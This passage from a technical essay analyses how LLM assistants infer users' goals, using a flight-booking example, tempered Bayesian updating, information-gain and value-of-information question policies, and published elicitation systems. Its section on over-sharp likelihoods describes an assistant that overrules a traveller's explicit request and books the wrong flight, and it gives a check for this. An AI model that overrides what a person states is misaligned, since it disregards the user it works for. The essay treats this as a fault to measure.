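Likelihoods from a language model may also understate how inconsistent people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, used 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. For example, a person might choose between a certain $4 and an even chance of $10. The gamble has the higher expected value, $5, but some people will take the $4.

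When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a participant would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the option of higher expected value, but for people's actual choices the correlation was only 0.48. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what humans had done.

The next table compares models' predictions with the share of people who chose each gamble.

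| Model | Correlation, no reasoning | Correlation, reasoning | Squared error, no reasoning | Squared error, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.128 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.114 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.137 | 0.160 |

Reasoning made the predictions better at identifying which gambles people favour but worse as probabilities, because they became too extreme. On a sample of 1,000 problems, the predictions made with reasoning did not vary between repeated calls at a temperature of 0.7, so a developer who estimated likelihoods by counting such replies would get only zeros and ones.

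Suppose a model assigns probability 0.95 to a money-saver booking the cheap flight and 0.05 to a time-saver booking it, when the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The likelihood ratio is then 19 instead of 3, and four cheap bookings multiply the odds that the traveller is a money-saver by 130,321 instead of 81. Raising the likelihood ratio to the power $\ln 3/\ln 19$, or about 0.37, would correct this. In the softmax choice model, the likelihood ratio is $e^{\beta d}$, and raising it to the power $\lambda$ gives $e^{\lambda\beta d}$, so using an exponent of 0.37 in this example is the same as assuming that the traveller's rationality parameter $\beta$ is 0.37 times as large.

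People make a similar assumption about each other. Liu and colleagues had models compare 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's, and both were close to a rational-choice model's. Several systems described in the introduction were judged by how well their posteriors matched human ratings, which can't reveal an error that people share. But the ranking task doesn't show how strong the models took each choice to be as evidence, so the evidence that their likelihoods are too extreme comes from the gambles.

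The models in that study date from 2024. Later work on different tasks mostly gives similar results. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* describes a game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100, trying to come closest to a target such as two-thirds of the average. According to PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, people's guesses in the two-thirds version averaged 36.73, so a guess of about 24.5 would have done best against them. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their average guesses ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. A guess of 2.80 makes sense only against opponents who reason many steps ahead.

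Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with people on risky choices and found that reasoning models tend towards rational choice. They studied the models' own choices, not predictions of what people would do, but Liu and colleagues had found similar results for both. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of experiments in operations management, found that models standing in for participants were on average closer to the optimal decision than people were. But when the task was to forecast demand in an unstable market, where the best weight on new data was 0.94, people gave it a weight of 0.89 and the models gave it weights between 0.26 and 0.71.

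### Tempered updating

Statisticians call updating with an exponent *tempered* Bayesian updating. For an exponent $\lambda$, the posterior is

$$P_\lambda(g \mid e) \propto P(g)\,P(e \mid g)^{\lambda}$$

This is the distribution $q$ that minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_g q(g)\,\big[-\ln P(e \mid g)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P)$$

The sum measures how badly the goals fit the evidence, and the KL divergence measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. The exponent sets the trade-off between them. A developer who distrusts the likelihoods can choose an exponent below 1.

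*Generalized* Bayesian updating goes further and allows other measures of fit. For example, a program could count the bookings $m(g)$ that were not the best choice for goal $g$ and use

$$P(g \mid e) \propto P(g)\,e^{-\eta\, m(g)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the penalty for each mismatch. If $\eta = \ln 3$, each mismatch divides a goal's weight by 3, which gives the same posterior as the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 suggested above for the flight task. Starting from equal priors, a goal with one mismatch in five bookings ends up nine times as probable as a goal with three. No goal is ever ruled out completely.

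To fit an exponent, a developer needs travellers whose goals are known. Suppose a program starts from even odds and assigns a probability of 0.988 that a traveller with four cheap bookings wants to save money, but interviews show that only 90% of such travellers do. The odds should be 9:1 instead of 81:1, so the exponent should be $\ln 9/\ln 81 = 0.5$. With more varied evidence, the developer can pick the exponent that gives the best logarithmic score on one group of travellers and check it on another. Different kinds of evidence may need different exponents, since repeated bookings overlap more than answers to separate questions.

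Choosing the exponent that best predicts each traveller's next booking requires no interviews, but that exponent can be far too large for inferring the goal. If four cheap bookings all follow from one decision, the right exponent for inferring the goal is 0.25. The fifth booking will almost certainly be cheap as well, but even a program that is certain the traveller wants to save money assigns a cheap booking a probability of only 0.75, so the best-fitting exponent is as large as possible.

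An exponent on the likelihoods also can't change the order of goals that start with equal priors. If a model assigns a sarcastic remark a higher probability under the wrong goal, that goal remains more probable at any positive exponent. Where the heuristic updates in Chen and colleagues' tests started from equal priors and picked the right answer more often than exact updating, weaker updating can't be the full explanation. The heuristics must have weighted some pieces of evidence differently from others or used information missing from the likelihoods.

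*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) relates language models to a method that discounts older evidence. With a discount of 0.5, for instance, an assistant halves its current log odds before adding each new booking. Four cheap bookings give odds of about 7.8:1, and further cheap bookings can never raise the odds above 9:1. Discounting suits travellers whose goals change, because old bookings are weaker evidence of what they want now.

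### Why a plateau is not caution

Weak updating can be correct, but even a cautious assistant responds to evidence, so the flat accuracy of small untrained models in the flight task doesn't look like sensible caution. The discounting assistant whose odds have levelled off at 9:1 returns to even odds after a single fast booking. An assistant with an exponent of 0.25 changes its log odds three times as much for a likelihood ratio of 27 as for a ratio of 3.

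The untrained Gemma 2, by contrast, learned no more from informative choices than from uninformative ones. The larger model in Ilanyan and Jain's poker games had a similar fault.

Qiu and colleagues showed Gemma the real participants' choices and then tested it on 100 new sets of flights, using the participants' stated preferences to determine the right answers. The untrained Gemma did best at first, probably because of its prior, but its accuracy fell as it saw more rounds of choices.

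Caution alone can't explain a fall like this. If weakened evidence would make an assistant abandon the goal its prior favours, the same evidence at full strength would too. When the likelihoods are right, such a change improves the assistant's guess about the goal on average. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general result from Good (1967), that evidence cannot on average hurt a Bayesian with a correct model of its source. If evidence does hurt on average, the language model has either misjudged the source or combined the evidence incorrectly. Gemma may have used a wrong likelihood, giving too much weight to choices that contradicted people's preferences.

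Some models have the opposite fault and give new evidence too much weight. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, reasoning models mostly overwrote their prior beliefs after the first batch of results. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a paper on a system for automated scientific discovery, gives an example in which a model had a strong prior for a hypothesis but gave a posterior of only 0.51 after new evidence. A program that combined the prior with the model's reading of the evidence got 0.74. Exact updating restores a prior that the model would otherwise ignore, but the result is more accurate only if the prior deserves that weight.

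A developer can test whether an assistant's small updates come from caution by changing the quality of the evidence while keeping the bookings the same. In one version of the prompt, the traveller compares flights before making each of four cheap bookings. In the other, the traveller compares flights once, and a website then repeats the booking automatically. A cautious assistant should be more confident about the traveller's goal in the first version. If it gives the same probability in both, its small updates don't reflect doubt about the evidence.

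## Effects on asking people what they want

An assistant that can question a traveller uses its probabilities to choose what to ask and when to stop. Errors in those probabilities therefore affect how often it interrupts people and how often it acts on the wrong goal.

### Expected information gain

A common way to choose a question is by its *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that its answer should bring. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

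$$H[P(g)] = -\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g)$$

which is 1 bit for two equally probable goals and 0 when one goal is certain. For a question $x$ with possible answers $y$, Filbry and colleagues give the expected gain in two equivalent forms:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[P(g)] - \sum_y P(y\mid x)\,H[P(g\mid x,y)] = H[P(y\mid x)] - \sum_g P(g)\,H[P(y\mid g,x)]$$

Suppose the assistant asks a traveller which they would take, a cheap, slow flight or a fast, expensive one. As before, travellers who want to save money pick the cheap flight with probability 0.75, and those who want to save time pick it with probability 0.25. If the two goals start out equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. Either answer makes one goal three times as probable as the other, which lowers the entropy to 0.81 bits, so the question provides 0.19 bits of information. It provides less on average when the assistant is already more certain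 of the goal.

| Probability of "save money" | Value of seeing one more choice |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.14 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.04 bits |
| 0.988 | 0.01 bits |

Suppose the assistant asks only when a question is worth at least 0.1 bits. If the evidence leaves the goals at even odds but the assistant wrongly assigns one of them a probability of 0.95, it values the question at 0.04 bits and stops asking. If four independent cheap bookings support a probability of 0.988 but the assistant stays at 0.75, it values the question at 0.14 bits instead of 0.01 and keeps asking.

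The second form of the formula shows why an unpredictable answer need not be informative. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of guessing a famous person. If the player asks whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, the answer has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the player knew who the person was, so the answer reveals almost nothing about who it is. If the player asks whether the person is European, the answer has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which only 0.17 would remain, so it gives 0.80 bits of information.

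### Information that doesn't change the booking

Bits take no account of what is at stake or how much trouble a question causes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, instead ask how much the answer should improve the final decision. If $U(g,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to a person with goal $g$, the value of a question is

$$\text{VoI}(x) = \sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\max_a \sum_g P(g\mid x,y)\,U(g,a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_g P(g)\,U(g,a)$$

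and the assistant asks only if this exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose the right flight is worth €100 to the traveller and the wrong one nothing. At even odds, seeing one choice raises the chance of booking the right flight from 50% to 75%, so the question is worth €25. At 0.75 it is worth nothing, although it still brings 0.14 bits. Even if the traveller picks the fast flight, the odds only return to even, and the cheap flight remains as good a booking as the fast one.

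But asking two questions can be worthwhile even when asking one is not. If the probability of "save money" starts at 0.75, the traveller has a 0.19 probability of picking the fast flight twice in a row, and those two choices would lower the probability of "save money" to 0.25. Switching to the fast flight then gains €50, so asking both questions is worth about €9. The methods of Dong and colleagues and of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look only one question ahead, so they would miss this.

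Both methods still did well in tests. Dong and colleagues compared theirs with rules that stop once confidence reaches a fixed level, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task. On household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

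### What each error does

Incoherence between goals mostly causes needless questions. Over-sharp likelihoods and missing goals mostly make an assistant act too soon, and also make it slow to yield when a person objects. A wrong prior or under-updating can cause either too many questions or too few.

Suppose the assistant can ask the traveller which flight they want and will get a reliable answer. The answer is worth €100 times the probability that the assistant would otherwise book the wrong flight.

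A miscalibrated prior can make an assistant ask too rarely or too often. Suppose half of all travellers want to save money, but the assistant starts with a probability of 0.95 that any given traveller does. It then values an answer at €5 when the answer is worth €50. If asking costs €10 of the traveller's time, the assistant books without asking and never hears the answers that would have corrected its prior. If instead 95% of travellers want to save money and the assistant starts at 0.5, it asks everyone, even though an answer is worth only €5 and asking costs €10.

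**Incoherence between separately scored goals.** In the earlier example, pulling each answer towards 0.5 reduced the probability of the leading goal from 0.8 to 0.34 on a list of ten, so the assistant would value a direct answer at €66 instead of €20. Incoherence can also make an irrelevant question look useful. Suppose a model gives "save money" a probability of 0.6, but raises it to 0.8 when a developer adds an answer to "tea or coffee?", whichever answer it is. The first form of the formula then gives the question a value of 0.25 bits, more than a real flight choice brings at even odds. Dong and colleagues' method is open to this error because it asks the model for new probabilities after each imagined answer.

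An assistant that under-updates will ask too many questions if it stops at a fixed confidence, because its confidence rises too slowly. But if it stops when questions seem uninformative, and judges them by its own weak updates, it will ask too few. With an update exponent of 0.25, it expects a flight choice to raise its confidence from 0.5 to only 0.57. It therefore estimates that the choice would provide 0.013 bits of information, and may never ask.

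In the earlier example, the assistant uses over-sharp likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.05 for a cheap booking, when the correct values are 0.75 and 0.25. At even odds, it calculates that seeing one choice would provide 0.71 bits of information, which favours asking once. If the traveller makes the cheap choice, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.95 to the traveller preferring cheap flights and books one, but the correct probability is 0.75. It will therefore book the wrong flight for one in four such travellers, although its estimate implies one in twenty.

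The same error can lead the assistant to overrule people. Suppose a traveller with four cheap bookings says, "This time I need to get there fast", and time-savers are 100 times as likely as money-savers to say this. With the correct likelihoods for the bookings, the statement lowers the odds of "save money" from 81:1 to 0.81:1, so the assistant should book the fast flight or ask. With the over-sharp likelihoods, it lowers them from 130,321:1 to about 1,300:1, so the assistant books the cheap flight anyway. This happens because the assistant overrates the bookings as evidence but judges the statement correctly. If it exaggerated both equally, the odds would still favour saving time.

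**A true goal missing from the list.** Suppose a traveller wants to avoid night flights, and the daytime flights happen to be cheap. After four bookings, an assistant whose list contains only "save money" and "save time" assigns a probability of 0.988 to "save money", and the expected information from another choice is 0.01 bits. The formula measures uncertainty among the listed goals, so its result can be near zero even when all of them are wrong. If the traveller then rejects a cheap night flight, the assistant can interpret this only as a wish to save time or as a slip.

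Some systems let the person or the program go beyond the listed possibilities. In a film task, Choudhury and colleagues made the last option of every multiple-choice question "none of the above". *GUIDE* (2026) includes questions that propose a new dimension of preference. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps a small set of hypotheses in plain English, merges those that overlap, and fills the free places with hypotheses about kinds of preference that the set doesn't yet cover.

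An assistant can also act without asking and let people correct it afterwards. REVOIR compares this approach with asking first, and in a question-answering task it often found no extra benefit from asking. That result depends on corrections being easy to make and on the assistant taking them seriously. A traveller can easily reject a proposed flight but may be unable to cancel a non-refundable ticket.

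### Four systems that move the arithmetic outside the model

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, give GPT-4 ten products of one type, such as phone cases. GPT-4 proposes eight yes-or-no questions and scores each possible answer against each product's description, giving 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not. A program starts with equal probabilities for the products, multiplies them by the scores, and asks the question with the lowest expected entropy. Because every score is 0 or 1, this question splits the remaining products most evenly.

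The experiment used 150 shopping tasks, with GPT-4 also playing the customer. After three questions, the system did better than two ordinary ways of prompting GPT-4 did after four. All the methods calculated the final probabilities in the same way, so the advantage came from better questions. Because the likelihood is all-or-nothing, one wrong score of 0 permanently eliminates the right product.

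*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that leaves even less of the inference to the language model. For news recommendation, GPT-4 lists ten features an article might have, ranks their importance, and identifies the features of new articles. The program converts the ranking into a prior over how much the reader cares about each feature. It then selects the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns that comparison into a readable question with example articles. After each choice, the program calculates the choice's likelihood with the Bradley–Terry model and updates a set of imagined readers.

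About 40 people in each condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real articles. OPEN predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did, even when both had the same answers. Its predictions also improved more when it chose the comparisons itself than when GPT-4 chose them. People questioned by GPT-4 alone complained that it repeated itself, and one felt it had its own "agenda". However, OPEN's features are fixed at the start, so it can't learn about a preference that GPT-4 left out.

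In BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, the language model proposes varied candidates in batches, so the method doesn't need a fixed list. The model also gives the probability of each answer under each candidate. The program discards a candidate if any answer received so far had a probability below 0.2 under it, then gives the remaining candidates equal probabilities. The model proposes questions, and the program uses the answer probabilities to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the one with the highest.

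In 20 Questions, BED-LLM raised success by an average of 37 percentage points over simply prompting the model. When GPT-4o had to guess animals, BED-LLM succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 45% for simple prompting and 83% for choosing the question that split the candidates most evenly. In the film task, BED-LLM asked 200 simulated users five questions each and then recommended ten films. Its recommendations received higher ratings than the alternatives', but the advantage was smaller than in 20 Questions.

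BED-LLM's update is much cruder than Bayes' rule. In the flight example, time-savers choose the cheap flight with probability 0.25, which is above the cut-off of 0.2. Both goals would therefore remain equally probable however many times the person chose the cheap flight, and the program would calculate the value of every further choice as 0.19 bits. This matters little for facts about animals, where most answers are clear, but people's choices are often this ambiguous.

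*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) treats answers as graded evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposes three questions at a time and estimates the probability of each answer under each hypothesis on a fixed list. The program replaces each of these likelihoods $P$ with $0.7P + 0.3$, so that an answer given zero probability under a hypothesis does not eliminate that hypothesis. It then applies Bayes' rule, looks ahead through possible follow-up questions, and stops when the probability of one hypothesis passes 0.8.

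Arnould and colleagues compared CA-BED with versions of an earlier system, Uncertainty of Thoughts, whose likelihoods are all 0 or 1 before any softening. Simple prompting solved 27.6% of the murder mysteries and 57.7% of the 20 Questions games.

| Likelihoods | Stops at | Mysteries solved | Average questions | 20 Questions solved | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.0 | 29.0% | 2.7 | 60.4% | 7.2 |
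| 0 or 1, softened | 1.0 | 41.0% | 10.0 | 89.2% | 19.8 |
| 0 or 1, softened | 0.8 | 33.0% | 5.3 | 90.1% | 12.8 |
| Graded, softened (CA-BED) | 0.8 | 46.0% | 7.9 | 82.9% | 12.8 |

In the top row, over-sharp likelihoods make the system act too early. In the second row, softened evidence can never make a hypothesis certain, so the system uses nearly all its allowed questions. The table supports softening more strongly than it supports using the model's graded numbers. Those numbers brought no gain in 20 Questions, and on the mysteries CA-BED's lead over the second row is within the margin of error, though CA-BED needed fewer questions.

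Softening every answer equally gives too little weight to plain statements. No answer can change the odds by a factor of more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Four cheap choices would take the softened odds to about 9:1 in favour of saving money. If the traveller then said outright that they wanted to save time, the odds would still be 2.7:1 in favour of saving money. A developer should therefore soften ambiguous choices more than direct statements.

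### Whether the model can do the whole update

Choudhury and colleagues restrict the model because they found its beliefs about the answer unreliable. When they sampled 200 guesses at a famous person's identity partway through a game, most were the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. GPT-4o mini proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after being told that the person was male. Without the filter that removes such contradictory guesses, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%. When GPT-4o was given the same kinds of candidates and questions but chose the most informative question itself, it succeeded 70% of the time.

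They argue that a model can estimate the probability of a "yes" more reliably than it can spread probability over every possible person or preference. They also suggest that training does little to help a model infer a particular user's goal, because only that user's answers reveal it.

Filbry and colleagues accept that these restrictions made sense for older models but doubt that current ones need them. Using the three open reasoning models from their other tests, they compared their rebuilt version of BED-LLM with a single prompt that described the procedure. With the prompt, each model had to list up to ten animals that fitted the answers, propose questions, estimate each question's information gain and output only the best question. This method matched BED-LLM throughout the game and sometimes did better.

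The result is good evidence that reasoning models can play 20 Questions without the outside program, but weaker evidence that their probabilities are right. The comparison measured how often the models identified the animal, without prompting them for probabilities. With 40 animals, it could also easily miss a difference of 10 percentage points. BED-LLM ignores graded evidence, so matching it is a less demanding test than matching exact Bayesian updating.

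Other results suggest that inference and questioning need separate tests. When Arnould and colleagues gave finished mystery conversations to DeepSeek's reasoning model, it solved 94.9% of those from simple prompting but only 43.0% of those from CA-BED. So a reasoning model may draw better conclusions than the program did, although simple prompting also produced more direct guesses, and a confirmed guess reveals the answer. But reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model ask when it should. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort rose.

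For now, a program should still do the Bayesian update when a developer can specify the likelihoods. In open-ended conversation, a reasoning model may do as well as a rigid procedure.

An explicit record of the assistant's beliefs is useful in both cases, and Filbry and colleagues recommend one even though they favour fewer restrictions. It keeps the probabilities consistent between conversations and lets a person inspect them. A traveller who reads "98% sure you want to save money" can object before the assistant books anything. The record should include the evidence too, so that the assistant can reconsider old bookings when it adds a goal. Without recorded probabilities, a developer can't tell whether the assistant stopped asking because it was sure or because it judged the question too burdensome.

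### Checks that don't require the true goals

A developer often can't find out what travellers wanted, but can see how they answer. If the assistant records the probability of each answer before it asks, the developer can compare these predictions with the replies. An assistant that starts with a probability of 0.95 that a traveller wants to save money predicts that 72.5% of travellers will choose the cheap flight first. If the goals are evenly split, only 50% will, and about 100 travellers are enough to detect the difference.

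The error from overly extreme likelihoods may appear only at the second choice. An assistant that correctly starts at even odds but uses likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.05 still predicts the frequency of first choices correctly. After a cheap first choice, it expects a second cheap choice 90.5% of the time, but the true figure is 62.5%. The two choices must be separate decisions, because a traveller who automatically repeats the first would make the assistant look right.

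The other checks need only the model and some saved or invented conversations.

| Check | Warning sign | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a goal, its opposite and a rewording in separate conversations | Opposites don't sum to 100%, or the two wordings get different probabilities | Incoherence between goals |
| Average the probabilities the model gives after each possible answer, weighted by how probable it considers that answer | The average differs from the current probability | Incoherent updating, which distorts the value of questions |
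| Calculate the information gain of an irrelevant question | The gain is clearly above zero | Incoherent updating or spurious likelihoods |
| Replay one, two, four and eight independent choices | Confidence rises more slowly than the model's own likelihoods imply | Under-updating |
| Remove the leading goal from the list and replay the conversation | The assistant becomes sure of another goal and doesn't ask | No protection against a missing goal |
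| Add a plain contradiction after several consistent choices | The assistant neither changes its plan nor asks | Failure to defer to the person |
| Raise the cost of a wrong booking and keep the evidence the same | The assistant asks no more often | A stopping rule that ignores the stakes |

The developer can compare the assistant's predictions with travellers' replies only when the assistant asks them, and an overconfident assistant rarely asks. The developer can make it also ask a small random share of the travellers for whom it would otherwise have booked straight away. If many of them give answers to which it had assigned a low probability, it has been booking too soon.
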